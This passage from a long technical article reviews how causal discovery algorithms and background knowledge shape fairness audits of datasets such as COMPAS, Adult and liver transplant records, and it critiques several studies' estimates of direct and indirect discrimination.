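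The right-hand column doesn't require neighbourhood to cause race, which few people would claim. A double-headed arrow between the two, as in the standard fairness model, gives the same figures. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) calls that model an equivalence class, meaning that the graphs that fit it share the same formulas for the fairness measures. Graphs in a search algorithm's equivalence class instead share the same independences, and their fairness measures can differ as much as the two columns above.

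### How far the effects move in real data

Binkytė and colleagues showed in 2023 how much can depend on the choice of graph. They set the significance level at 0.01 and used only the order of events as background knowledge. They sorted the variables into tiers and allowed each variable to affect only others in its own tier or a later one. When a search left links undirected, they tried every combination of directions that added no new collider, estimated the effects under each and reported the range.

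In the COMPAS analysis, race, sex and age shared the first tier, followed by prior offences and then reoffending. In Adult, sex and age shared the first tier. The role of age mattered a great deal in several of Binkytė and colleagues' datasets:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Total effect if age is a confounder | Total effect if age is a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 0.050 | 0.125 |
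| Adult | Sex | 0.157 | 0.196 |
| German credit | Sex | 0.021 | 0.074 |
| Communities and crime | Race | 0.303 | 0.394 |

In the COMPAS row, sex has the same role as age in each column. The lower figure comes from FCI's graph and the higher one from PC's and GES's. The Adult figures are from GES and the German credit ones from PC. Each record in the last dataset describes a community rather than a person, so race and age there are features of a place.

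When a graph has no confounders, the total effect equals the raw gap. On the communities data, LiNGAM found only the direct path from race to violent crime, while the other methods found seven or nine paths. LiNGAM's total effect was still close to theirs. Binkytė and colleagues consider that total correct but LiNGAM's split between direct and indirect effects flawed.

The splits varied more than the totals. Binkytė and colleagues use "indirect discrimination" for the effect that runs only through variables they consider unacceptable grounds for a difference, such as age or marital status. They count any path that includes an "explaining" variable, such as prior offences or education, separately. Which variables belong in each group is a judgement about fairness. In PC's graph of the COMPAS data, indirect discrimination was 0.096 against non-white defendants when race affected both age and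 sex. Reversing the link between race and age changed it to −0.064, which would favour non-white defendants. On the Adult data, indirect discrimination for women ranged from −0.003 to 0.184 under PC and FCI.

### What "race causes age" could mean

The upper figures in these ranges depend on race or sex having an effect on age. Taken literally, that is impossible, since changing people's race or sex wouldn't change when they were born. There are still several reasons why race and age might correlate in a file of arrests:

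- Migration and birth rates can make one group younger than another in the whole population. This is a shared history, which a double-headed arrow represents.
- Police may arrest young people from one group more readily than young people from another. The correlation then comes from selection, and neither variable affects the other.
- The age column records age at arrest. If police start stopping Black men earlier in life than white men, race does affect how old people are when they enter the file.

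The last of these comes closest to making age a mediator, but only in an audit that follows people from birth. By the time an officer or a judge sees a defendant, the defendant's age is already fixed. An audit that started at birth would also need data on people the police never arrested, because race would affect both who is in the file and how old they are.

Selection is almost the only candidate explanation for a correlation between race and sex, since chance settles a child's sex at conception. The correlation doesn't seem to be specific to one program. *D-BIAS* (2022) describes an interactive tool for finding and reducing bias, and its graph of the COMPAS data also linked race to both age and gender. According to the paper, African Americans make up 60% of the dataset but 17% of Florida's population.

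PC's COMPAS graph leaves the links from race to age and to sex undirected, which allows four combinations of directions. PC's rules exclude the one in which both arrows point into race, because race would then be a new collider. In each of the other three, race causes age, sex or both. Replacing the links with double-headed arrows would also make race a collider. An auditor who believes that race causes neither age nor sex must therefore reject every graph in the class and conclude that the problem arose earlier, for example from a mistaken test, a hidden cause or selection.

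Both age and sex are confounders in FCI's graph, which gives the lowest estimate of the total effect, 0.050, or 40% of the raw gap. Every higher estimate comes from a graph in which race affects age or sex, so most of the range of estimates depends on directions that background knowledge rules out. The low figure is easier to defend, although it still relies on the assumption that nothing unrecorded confounds race and reoffending.

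Selection can also explain the link between sex and age in Adult. Suppose a town has equal numbers of men and women, and half of each group is under 40. All the men work, but only 80% of the younger women and 40% of the older women do. In a dataset of the town's workers, half of the men and two thirds of the women are under 40, so sex predicts age although neither affects the other.

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, give a formal check for such problems. They assume that sex is as good as random in the whole population. The usual graphs for Adult, in which sex has no causes and shares no hidden causes with other variables, also require sex to be as good as random within the dataset. For that to hold, the men in the dataset would have to match what the women in it would have been like as men.

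Women are a little under half as likely as men to be in the Adult dataset. Fawkes and colleagues prove that if sex were as good as random within the dataset, no woman's chance of inclusion could exceed that ratio, whatever her characteristics. But Adult includes every woman in the census sample who meets its rules on hours and earnings, so their chance is 1. Sex is therefore not as good as random in Adult, and the usual graphs must be wrong about it. Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of this argument because it is not as good as random even in the whole population.

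Treating age as a confounder, by comparing men and women of the same age, is enough if only sex and age affect who gets into the file. But if something unrecorded affects both selection and the outcome, this deals only with the part of the problem that comes from age. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) gives the example of police records of drug offences, which can't be used to tell whether race affects offending or whether race and a hidden cause of offending both affect whom the police select.

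### Are the splits believable?

Reversing an arrow can change the sign of an effect, as in the study's most striking result, on COMPAS, but the reported numbers look too large. When age is a confounder and race affects sex, the only path that counts as indirect discrimination is race → sex → reoffending. Its effect is roughly the effect of race on the share of men multiplied by the effect of being a man on the chance of reoffending. Even if being a man raised that chance by 20 percentage points, the share of men would have to differ by 32 points between the racial groups to give an effect of 0.064.

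The separate results are also hard to reconcile with the combined one. Indirect discrimination was −0.064 with only sex as a mediator, −0.018 with only age, and +0.096 with both. Binkytė and colleagues call the change of sign an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association reverses when an analyst conditions on another variable. But age and sex would have to interact very strongly for two small negative effects to combine into a larger positive one.

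The direct effect has a similar problem. It rose from −0.012 to 0.067 when sex changed from a mediator to a confounder and age stayed a mediator. Both versions compare defendants of different races who have the same age, sex and prior offences. Only the weights differ, with the first version using the mix of men and women in one racial group and the second using the mix in the whole file. If the effect of race were 20 percentage points larger for men than for women, the share of men would have to change by about 40 percentage points to produce that rise.

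An estimation problem seems more likely than a real reversal. The data are public, so anyone can check by counting the men in each racial group and calculating the effects directly from the formulas. Such a problem is less likely to affect the total effects, because estimating them requires only adjusting for age and sex, without dividing the effect among paths.

In the Adult dataset, ruling out an effect of sex on age narrows the range for each algorithm, but the algorithms still give different results. It removes the upper figure of 0.184 and leaves PC and FCI with −0.003 and GES with 0.119. The difference comes from how their graphs treat education. In GES's graph, sex affects income only through marital status, which counts as indirect discrimination. In PC's and FCI's graphs, sex also affects education, and any effect that passes through education counts as explained.

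The GES figures aren't quite consistent, either. With age as a confounder, there is no direct effect and no explained path, so the total effect should equal indirect discrimination, but the reported values are 0.157 and 0.119, respectively. Until someone explains the difference, the Adult splits are better evidence that the choice of graph changes the results than of how much it changes them.

### When the whole gap becomes spurious

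Ruling out impossible arrows can also lead to the opposite extreme. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) ran FCI on the COMPAS data. They forbade arrows between race, sex and age, and from a defendant's criminal record to any of the three, but allowed hidden common causes wherever these were possible. The outcome was whether COMPAS gave a defendant a risk score above 5 out of 10.

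In the final graph, no directed path leads from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects of race are zero by construction. African American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score, and the whole gap counts as spurious (95% interval 23.5 to 27.7 points).

In the most extreme of Binkytė and colleagues' COMPAS graphs, the entire racial gap is an effect of race, while in this graph none of it is. The studies measure different outcomes, so the effect sizes aren't comparable, but in both the result follows from the directions of the links at race. The zero is hard to accept because it requires race to have no effect on a person's criminal record, although the New York evidence suggests that race affects whom the police stop. Rho and colleagues themselves introduce the problem with a graph in which racial bias affects prior records.

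A simulation in the same paper shows why FCI gives so little protection here. The true graph had no hidden common causes, but Rho and colleagues couldn't use FCI to rule out such causes, even with 50,000 records and the knowledge that the outcome came last. In Zanna and colleagues' comparison on the Adult dataset, FCI also left the paths from sex, race and age to income unresolved.

A spurious gap may still be harmful. Rho and colleagues consider the path unfair because the outcome is an algorithm's output and nobody knows all the variables involved. They give the defendant's zip code as an example of a possible hidden cause. They suggest the argument would be weaker if the outcome were actual reoffending.

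### Heart failure: roles that change because links are missing

A variable can also change from mediator to confounder even if no arrow reverses. This may have happened in Nagesh and colleagues' study of gender and death among 299 heart failure patients. The graph they built with a clinical expert links 27 of the 78 pairs of variables. Of those 27 links, a version of LiNGAM found ten, PC and FCI found seven, and GES found six.

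Nagesh and colleagues then estimated the effects of gender under the expert's graph and under FCI's:

| | Expert's graph | FCI's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | −6.88% | +3.17% |
| Indirect effect | −4.48% | +5.03% |
| Standard deviation of each | Above 39% | Below 10% |

Both effects change sign, but the estimates are too noisy for the change to mean much. The direct effect moves by about 10 percentage points, roughly a quarter of its standard deviation under the expert's graph. Nagesh and colleagues call the estimates under that graph unreliable.

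All the variables except ejection fraction changed from mediator to confounder, and that change doesn't depend on those noisy estimates. Even ejection fraction's contribution fell, from 3.59% to 2.41%. But Nagesh and colleagues mark some of the variables as isolated in FCI's graph, meaning they have no links at all. The standard fairness model has no category for such a variable. Since gender doesn't appear to affect it, it is classed as a confounder by default, although a variable with no links can't confound anything.

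Isolated variables are unsurprising with only 299 patients, because a simple test at the 5% level keeps a link only if the correlation is about 0.11 or stronger. An auditor should therefore check whether a "confounder" in a learned graph has any links before reporting that part of a gap is spurious. If it has none, the search has only failed to find a role for it.

The expert's graph is also an unreliable standard. It rests on one expert's views and published research, and it contains cycles, which the formulas for direct and indirect effects don't allow. If every covariate except ejection fraction began as a mediator, the graph also makes a patient's age an effect of gender.

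The expert's graph reasonably treats poor follow-up as a cause of death, but the follow-up time column records how long each patient was observed, and observation stops when a patient dies. Follow-up time is therefore partly an effect of death. It is neither a confounder nor a mediator, and adjusting for it can distort the estimated effect of gender under both graphs.

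## Narrowing the search: background knowledge and tests of the direct link

An auditor already knows some causal facts, such as that income can't change a person's sex. Giving the algorithm these facts before the search rules out some of the mistakes it could make. But if the auditor states something false, the learned graph will contain the error, and more data won't correct it.

### Forbidden links, required links and tiers

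Background knowledge is "hard" if the learned graph must satisfy it. *Typing assumptions improve identification in causal discovery* (2021) lists several kinds. The auditor can forbid or require particular links, put all the variables in order, sort them into ordered tiers, or state that one variable affects another, directly or through other variables. Tiers only rule arrows out, so the search still has to determine which of the remaining arrows exist.

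This knowledge often comes from the order of events, although Fang, Zhao and colleagues also mention earlier experiments as a source. For example, an experiment that varied the names on CVs could justify requiring an arrow from name to job offer.

Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2024), in *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both*, propose sorting variables into three tiers for fairness work: protected attributes first, the outcome last and everything else in between. They tested this ordering on eight known graphs, with 500 to 10,000 simulated records. The table shows the average numbers of correct and wrong links, each as a percentage of the number of true links.

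| Method | Correct, no tiers | Correct, tiers | Wrong, no tiers | Wrong, tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 54% | 55% | 33% | 22% |
| Hill climbing | 58% | 73% | 38% | 19% |
| LiNGAM | 52% | 69% | 98% | 68% |

Hill climbing, a simpler relative of GES, gains more from the tiers than PC does because its search excludes forbidden arrows. This version of PC uses the tiers only at the end, to direct links that are still undirected. They can't restore a link that PC has deleted, and they don't remove an arrow into sex that PC has already drawn.

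The fall in wrong links is more certain than the rise in correct ones. For correct links with tiers, averaging over the methods gives 66%, but averaging over the sample sizes gives 61%. The two should match if every method ran at every sample size.

The tiers in this test were also right by design, because Cohausz and colleagues chose variables without causes as the protected attributes and a variable without effects as the outcome. A later study by Cohausz, *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), again reports that such knowledge makes graphs more accurate and helps with fairness assessments. With real data, however, each rule can fail:

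| Rule | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the file causes sex | Hardly anywhere, but selection can still link sex to earlier variables |
| Nothing in the file causes race | The file describes the person's parents, or a program guessed race from an address |
| Sex and race don't cause age | The column gives age at arrest, and the audit starts at birth |
| The outcome causes nothing in the file | Somebody filled in a column after the outcome, such as follow-up time |

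For the second rule, *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) gives the example of a mother's ethnicity, which influences her child's. It recommends treating the mother's ethnicity as a protected attribute too.

The third rule is hard to apply. If race is alone in the top tier, any link between race and age must run from race to age. Binkytė and colleagues put race, sex and age in the same tier, which still allowed PC to draw that arrow. None of the three causes another, but if an auditor banned all links among them, the graph would show race as unrelated to age and sex, because PC and GES have no double-headed arrows. Neither age nor sex could then be a confounder, and in the COMPAS data the whole raw gap in reoffending would again count as an effect of race. It is better to allow arrows from age and sex to race and read them as stand-ins for double-headed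 arrows, which lead to the same formulas.

Banning a real effect can do even more damage. In the firm that promotes people according to sex and experience and then pays everyone by grade, managers might say that promotion panels never learn a candidate's sex, so the auditor forbids the arrow from sex to grade. The reverse arrow is also ruled out because grade can't cause sex, so the search can't link the two. It won't link sex to pay either, because sex doesn't predict pay among people in the same grade. Sex ends up with no links, and its estimated total effect on pay is exactly zero, although men and women earn different amounts. The auditor can catch this mistake by checking the raw pay gap, because a graph in which sex has no links implies that there is no gap.

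Requiring a link causes the opposite problem. If the auditor requires an arrow from sex to pay, the graph will show one whatever the data contain, so only the estimated size of the effect can count as evidence.

Using more tiers settles the direction of more links, but it gives the auditor more chances to be wrong. *Do we become wiser with time?* (2023) suggests dividing the first wave of a children's study into what happened before and after birth, and notes that such detail takes more effort to obtain. Adult records a person's marital status and job at the same moment, so neither clearly comes first. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) uses tiers in searches that allow for hidden variables, but it assumes that the tiers are correct.

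### Sorting the variables instead

An auditor who uses the standard fairness model can skip most of the search. The audit treats the attribute as given from a particular moment, and the auditor groups columns settled before that moment with the confounders and later columns with the mediators. The auditor then estimates the direct effect instead of using an algorithm to decide whether the direct link exists. This avoids the errors of a search, but it doesn't show which mediator carries the indirect effect, and it requires the auditor to place every column correctly.

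A compromise is to group the variables and learn only the links between groups. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) works with partly known graphs of this kind. The user doesn't have to know which group comes first, but the arrows between the groups must not form a cycle. Putting education and job grade in one group and experience in another would break this rule, because education affects experience and experience affects grade.

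### What a partly directed graph can settle

Even with background knowledge, some links usually stay undirected. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows what an auditor can still conclude about which variables are descendants of the attribute, meaning that the attribute affects them directly or through other variables. A variable is a definite descendant if it is a descendant in every graph that the undirected links allow, a definite non-descendant if it is a descendant in none of them, and a possible descendant otherwise. A definite non-descendant can't be a mediator, while a possible descendant could be a mediator or a confounder.

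A variable can be a definite descendant of the attribute even if no arrow leaves the attribute. Suppose race has undirected links to neighbourhood and school, which aren't linked to each other but each have an arrow to the loan decision. If both undirected links pointed into race, race would be a collider, and the search would have directed them that way. At least one link must point away from race, so race affects the loan decision through neighbourhood, school or both.

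"Definite" here means definite if the search got the links right. The same reasoning led PC to draw race as a cause of age, sex or both in its COMPAS graph.

If nothing in the graph causes the attribute, all of the attribute's links point away from it. Every other variable is then either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant, even if some links elsewhere are still undirected. The descendants are the variables that can be reached from the attribute without going against an arrow.

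Zuo and colleagues use this result to build predictors that satisfy counterfactual fairness, meaning each person's prediction would be the same if their protected attribute had been different. A predictor that uses only non-descendants of the attribute satisfies it. When nothing causes the attribute, one can therefore build such a predictor as if the whole graph were known.

These methods assume no selection bias or hidden confounding, because discovery algorithms don't work well otherwise. Audit data often violate both assumptions. The resulting errors may do little harm to a predictor. If the graph wrongly shows age as an effect of race, the predictor leaves out age and loses some accuracy. An audit using the same graph would count differences due to age as an effect of race.

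*Local Causal Discovery with Background Knowledge* (2024) compares predictors that leave out any remaining possible descendants with predictors that include them. Leaving them out is stricter. An audit has no equally safe option, because the auditor has to treat each possible descendant as either a mediator or a confounder, and either choice can be wrong.

Interventional fairness is a weaker goal, which requires only that changing everyone's attribute would leave the overall distribution of predictions unchanged, even if some people's predictions changed. The startup's hiring rule could pass, because its effects on younger and older applicants cancelled out. A predictor can use descendants of the attribute as long as their effects balance out. If the graph is only partly directed, the developer can estimate the attribute's effect under each permitted set of directions and train the predictor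 to reduce the largest one. This protects against links whose direction is unknown, but not against false or missing links.

### LD3: searching only around the outcome

An auditor who wants to know only whether the attribute directly affects the outcome doesn't need the rest of the graph. *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* (Maasch, Gan and colleagues, 2024) proposes LD3 (local discovery for direct discrimination), which looks for the direct causes of the outcome and then tests whether the attribute is one of them.

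Take the firm that pays by grade again, and add a column for height, which depends on sex and has no effect on anything. LD3 works as follows:

1. It drops columns that are unrelated to both sex and pay. It also drops columns whose association with pay disappears when sex is held fixed, such as height.
2. It sets aside columns that are independent of sex overall but not among people with the same pay. Experience is one of these. Two people on the same pay are likely to be in the same grade, and the one whose sex was a disadvantage probably needed more experience to get there.
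3. It tests each remaining column against pay while holding sex and all the other columns fixed, including those it set aside. Grade still predicts pay, so it counts as a direct cause.
4. It tests the columns it set aside. With sex and grade held fixed, experience doesn't predict pay, so it isn't a direct cause.
5. It tests sex against pay while holding fixed the direct causes from step 3. The two are independent, so LD3 reports no direct link.

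The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of columns, whereas for PC it can grow exponentially. LD3 also never tests the attribute against the outcome without first looking for other direct causes. In the earlier example where better training cancelled out lower pay for women, PC deleted the link between sex and pay. LD3 would identify training as a direct cause and then compare men and women with the same training, which would reveal the direct effect. (LD3's proof assumes faithfulness, which this example violates, but the method works here anyway.)

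To estimate the size of the effect, Maasch and colleagues use the weighted controlled direct effect. With one mediator C and no confounding, it is:

WCDE = Σ_c [P(y | a₁, c) − P(y | a₀, c)] × P(c)

The natural direct effect uses P(c | a₀) as the weight instead. In the example of sex, degree field and job offers, switching to P(c) tripled the effect. Neither measure is wrong, but an auditor shouldn't compare one study's weighted effect with another's natural effect. A value of zero on either measure doesn't rule out a direct link.

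LD3 mainly assumes that the outcome has no measured descendants and that the data include every direct cause of the outcome. Under the first assumption, a column such as follow-up time would have to be removed. The second is weaker than the usual assumption of no hidden common causes, because it allows hidden causes of other variables. But it fails in the firm where an unrecorded skill affected both grade and pay. The skill is a direct cause of pay, so LD3 would report a false link from sex to pay.

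To detect such cases, Cohausz and colleagues' software warns of a missing variable when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. In their example, a professor discriminates against one gender in a course, and students' motivation affects their results in both that course and a later one. If nobody recorded motivation, gender will seem to affect the later result directly, in the opposite direction to the discrimination. The warning is useful but doesn't establish that a variable is missing, because real effects can also have opposite signs, as they did in the training example.

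With a perfect independence test, LD3 found exactly the right direct causes in 90 random graphs with 5 to 500 variables. With real data, step 3 can be difficult because it may hold nearly every column fixed at once. Ten yes/no columns have 1,024 combinations, which leaves about six people per combination in a file of 6,150. If LD3 missed the link from grade to pay because these groups were so small, it would hold nothing fixed in step 5 and report the whole pay gap as a direct link. Missed links in LD3 can therefore create a false finding of discrimination, whereas in PC they usually make the graph too sparse.

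If both assumptions hold, the auditor could also skip LD3 and adjust for every column. Maasch and colleagues advise against this because unnecessary columns make the estimate less precise. In their linear simulation, adjusting for everything made the variance 7.8 to 9.6 times as large as adjusting only for the direct causes, which is about the same loss of precision as discarding almost nine tenths of the records.

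### Liver transplants

Maasch and colleagues used LD3 to study whether sex affects who receives a liver transplant in the United States. They had data on 21,101 adult patients from 2017–2019 and 22,807 from 2020–2022. LD3 found a direct link from sex in every run, and the weighted effect was statistically significant each time (p < 0.005). The other direct causes it identified included factors in the allocation policy, such as region and the patient's initial MELD score, a measure of liver disease severity. They also included ethnicity, education and payment method.

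PC and LDECC, another local method, also found a direct link from sex, but this adds little support because both often left out known policy factors. Sometimes they found no other direct causes at all, and then the "direct" link is just the raw gap between men and women.

PC took up to 5,870 times as long as LD3. It also drew arrows from height and weight to sex and from blood type to age. A rule that nothing causes sex would have excluded the arrows into sex. LDECC drew arrows out of the outcome, which LD3 rules out by assumption. LD3's results are therefore more plausible partly because of background knowledge that an auditor could also give to the other methods.

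The link from sex may not be direct either. MELD scores change while patients wait, so the initial score only approximates the score that counts when a liver becomes available. Part of an indirect effect may therefore look direct, as with the questionnaire on experience. Maasch and colleagues describe their results as preliminary indicators that need further analysis.

### COMPAS scores and reoffending

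For COMPAS, Maasch and colleagues analysed 6,150 defendants, 3,696 Black and 2,454 white. They used two outcomes, the tool's general risk score and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. They ran each analysis at significance levels of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05.

At every level, LD3, PC and LDECC all found a direct link from race to the COMPAS risk score, and the weighted effect had a p-value of 0.000. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, states that the score takes juvenile delinquency into account. LD3 found the link from juvenile delinquency to the score every time, while PC and LDECC never did.

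For actual reoffending, LD3 found no significant effect of race at any of the three significance levels used for discovery (p = 0.87, 0.68 and 0.77). With PC and LDECC, the p-values varied between 0.000 and more than 0.4, so an auditor using either method could have reached opposite conclusions by changing the level. LD3's three results come from the same records, so their agreement shows that the level made little difference but doesn't show that race has no effect.

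ProPublica's two-year reoffending data also contain a mistake, which Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. ProPublica left out people it couldn't follow for two years if they hadn't reoffended, but kept them if they had. This makes reoffending look more common than it was. By itself, the mistake shouldn't create or hide a link between reoffending and race, provided that when people entered the data is unrelated to their race.

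### Does COMPAS depend on race directly?

LD3's assumption that the data include every direct cause fails for the risk score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, compared the score's documented inputs with the public data, to which they had added probation records. Besides two age variables, the general score uses 26 questionnaire items. The data contain all four items on criminal involvement, but none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

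If race affects schooling and jobs, and these affect the score, LD3 can find a direct link from race even if COMPAS ignores race. Maasch and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that unobserved variables could explain some of the effect. They add that nobody can check this with ProPublica's data alone, but the documentation shows that direct causes are missing.

ProPublica had earlier concluded that being Black leads to a higher score even after accounting for age, sex and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues object that it sorted people into three broad age ranges. They looked at the lowest general scores at each age, where other factors should add little or nothing. These scores fall by 0.056 points per year until about age 33, and more slowly after that. If the Black defendants in a young age range were on average two years younger than the white defendants, age alone would produce a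 gap of about 0.1 points. LD3 could have the same problem, because the χ² tests that Maasch and colleagues used require categories.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the estimated effect of age and tried to predict the rest of the score from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race to a linear model reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 points, and three more flexible models improved by similarly small amounts. Rudin and colleagues therefore hypothesise that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" once age and criminal history are taken into account.

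But a small improvement in prediction doesn't necessarily mean a small gap between racial groups. For race to reduce the linear model's error this much, the adjusted scores of at least two groups must differ by about 0.22 points. For a defendant under 33, being four years younger makes the same difference. With 6,150 records and two groups of similar size, a test at α = 0.01 would usually detect a gap a fifth as large. The two studies' results are therefore more alike than their conclusions. In both, race still predicts the score after accounting for the recorded variables, and neither shows whether COMPAS uses race or the missing items explain the difference.

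Northpointe's representatives replied that the published formula, in which the score changes linearly with age, was only an informal description. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that they were right about age. Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests rather than charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between criminal history and the score, but they couldn't go much further without the missing items.

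Another dispute concerned the length of the 137-item questionnaire. The *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant (formerly Northpointe) says that most of the items assess people's needs and don't affect the risk score. That makes the score simpler than critics had assumed, but an outside auditor still lacks 22 of the 26 items behind the general score.

The direct causes of a computer-generated score are the program's inputs, so nobody should need causal discovery to find them. Northpointe says every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and the scoring process, so an agency could check whether race is an input and, if it is, score the same questionnaire twice with only the race changed. If race isn't an input or changing it makes no difference, COMPAS doesn't use race directly. The audit could then turn to questions that might act as proxies for race, such as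 how hard the person finds it to get a job that pays above the minimum wage.

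## Testing whether a finding survives other graphs and hidden causes

An agency that runs COMPAS can change one input and score the same questionnaire again. An auditor usually can't rerun an employer's or a court's decisions that way and has to test a learned link less directly. The easiest way is to run the causal discovery search again.

### Resampling the records

Bootstrapping shows whether the link from the protected attribute to the outcome depends on a handful of records. From a file of n records, the auditor draws n at random with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor then runs the whole search on the new file, repeats the process a few hundred times, and counts how often the link appears.

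The share of resamples in which a link appears is not the probability that the link is real. Suppose a real link is so weak that the search would find it in half of all new datasets. The link will appear in 84% of the resamples if the auditor's one dataset happens to put the test statistic one standard error above the threshold, but in only 16% if the statistic falls one standard error below it.

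Resampling also makes unrelated variables look related, because each resample keeps the chance patterns of the original data and adds some of its own. A test at α = 0.01 finds a dependence between two independent variables in 1% of new datasets, but in about 7% of resamples on average. Drawing half of the records without replacement avoids this, but it misses more of the weak real links.

Hidden causes are a bigger problem because resampling can't reveal them. In the firm where an unrecorded skill affects both job grade and pay, sex has no direct effect on pay. With 1,000 typical records and α = 0.01, PC would still link sex to pay in more than 99.9% of resamples, because the skill is missing from every one of them. More records would bring the figure closer to 100%. Repeated runs of a language model have the same weakness. Graph-of-Thoughts, for example, reached the wrong verdict in all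 five runs. A link that appears in few resamples is doubtful, but one that appears in nearly all of them could still be due to a hidden cause, since consistency only rules out bad luck in the sample.

### Reporting a range over graphs and algorithms

Next, the auditor can list every graph in the equivalence class, discard those that contradict known facts, estimate the effect under each of the others and report the lowest and highest values. For the bank that approves 54% of one racial group and 32% of the other, the estimated total effect of race is 10 or 22 percentage points, depending on the role of neighbourhood. The estimated direct effect is 10 points under both graphs. The average of the two totals, 16 points, is wrong under both.

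The range covers only the graphs that the search returned. If the search missed a link or added a false one, the true effect may lie outside the range. Running several algorithms helps, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two algorithms each have a 10% chance of drawing a particular false link. If their errors are independent, both will draw it 1% of the time. If the errors come from a column missing from the data, both will draw it 10% of the time, and their agreement is no extra evidence that the link is real.

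Zanna and colleagues report that PC and GES both find a direct link from sex to salary in the Adult data. This agreement is weak evidence because both algorithms assume that there are no hidden common causes. A third algorithm that shared the assumption would have added little. A better choice is one with different assumptions, such as FCI, which allows for hidden causes, or DirectLiNGAM, which doesn't need faithfulness. Even adding these wouldn't be enough for the firm with the unrecorded skill, since FCI also keeps the false link between sex and pay.

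### Carrying the uncertainty into the fairness measure

An auditor can combine resampling with a range of results across graphs. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) do this in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* for counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would be the same if their protected attribute were different. They resample the data and run Best Order Score Search (BOSS), which tries different orderings of the variables and scores the resulting graphs. They then list every graph in each equivalence class and fit linear equations to each graph.

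The equations produce an altered record for each person. In one example, a tax authority predicts fraud from income, and being local rather than an immigrant adds 0.2 to a person's income on a scale from 0 to 1. Bob is local and has an income of 0.9, so as an immigrant he would have 0.7. The auditor gives the model both records and compares the predictions. Among people with a negative prediction, the positive switch rate is the share whose prediction would become positive with the altered record. The auditor calculates one rate for each graph and reports the mean and a 95% interval.

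Valério and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated people with a protected attribute A and two other variables, X₁ and X₂. These are the results for a logistic regression model when A changes from 0 to 1:

| What the auditor tells the search | Graphs | Mean switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 327 | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 109 | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
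| A does not affect X₁ | 209 | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 |

The mean in the top row, 0.205, is misleading because hardly any graph gives a switch rate near it. The wide interval is more useful. The reported numbers of graphs imply that A affects both other variables in a third of the 327 graphs, where the switch rate is close to 0.58, and affects nothing in most of the rest, where the rate is zero.

The bottom row is more worrying, because the statement about X₁ is false. The search still found that A and X₁ were linked, so it made X₁ a cause of A, and A then affected almost nothing. An auditor who believed that statement would have reported no discrimination, with a narrow interval to support it.

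Valério and colleagues also measure how much the graphs disagree. If an arrow appears in a share p of them, its entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is 1 for an arrow that appears in half of the graphs and 0 for one that appears in all or none. H is then averaged over all the arrows that appear at least once. A false link in every graph contributes zero, so a low average doesn't mean the graphs are right. A higher average also doesn't always come with wider intervals for the switch rates. On the Adult dataset, giving the search the order of events raised the average from 0.50 to 0.67, but the intervals stayed narrow or shrank.

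For COMPAS, they audited three models that predict reoffending without using the race column. They put race, age and sex first in the causal order and allowed no links among them. Of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend, between 27% and 42%, depending on the model, were predicted to reoffend when their race was changed to African American. The intervals were very narrow (for one model both ends were 0.288), so the choice among these graphs hardly mattered. But the intervals leave out sampling error in the test set, which would add at least 2.5 percentage points either way even if all 1,230 test defendants had counted towards the rate. They also leave out hidden causes, which the method assumes don't exist. If something unrecorded explains part of the association between race and prior convictions, the audit will count that part as an effect of race whichever of the graphs it uses.

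On Adult, the same method pointed to no discrimination, with much uncertainty, when the search had no background knowledge. With the order of events, it found unfairness to women with high confidence. But this analysis used only ten resamples, and a link that the search misses 20% of the time would still appear in all ten about 11% of the time. (The paper also reports 29 distinct equivalence classes but only 16 graphs for the search with background knowledge, which is impossible.)

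Listing every graph takes too long when there are many variables. Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, list only the sets of variables that the protected attribute could affect. They find these sets with tests that use the links around the attribute, then calculate the effect for each set and report the lowest and highest values. With k uncertain variables among the characteristics that define a group of people, there are at most 2ᵏ sets to try.

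They checked the ranges on simulated data with 20 variables and 40 links, for four groups of people:

| Group | Reported range | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.173 to 0.446 | 0.186 |
| 2 | −0.098 to 0.188 | −0.055 |
| 3 | −0.023 to 0.232 | 0.211 |
| 4 | −0.102 to 0.197 | 0.146 |

All four ranges contain the true effect, but three also contain zero. An auditor could not tell whether group 3 faced any discrimination, although its true effect is the largest of the four.

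The method has a different problem when the auditor knows that no variable in the dataset causes the attribute, as with sex. It is then certain which variables are descendants of the attribute, so the range shrinks to a single number, however uncertain it is which links exist. In their tests on Adult, COMPAS and a health insurance dataset, Su and colleagues picked a graph at random from the class that PC had learned and treated it as the truth. Those tests therefore can't show what happens when PC returns the wrong class. In simulations where they removed or reversed arrows, their method became less fair as the errors increased, though more slowly than competing methods.

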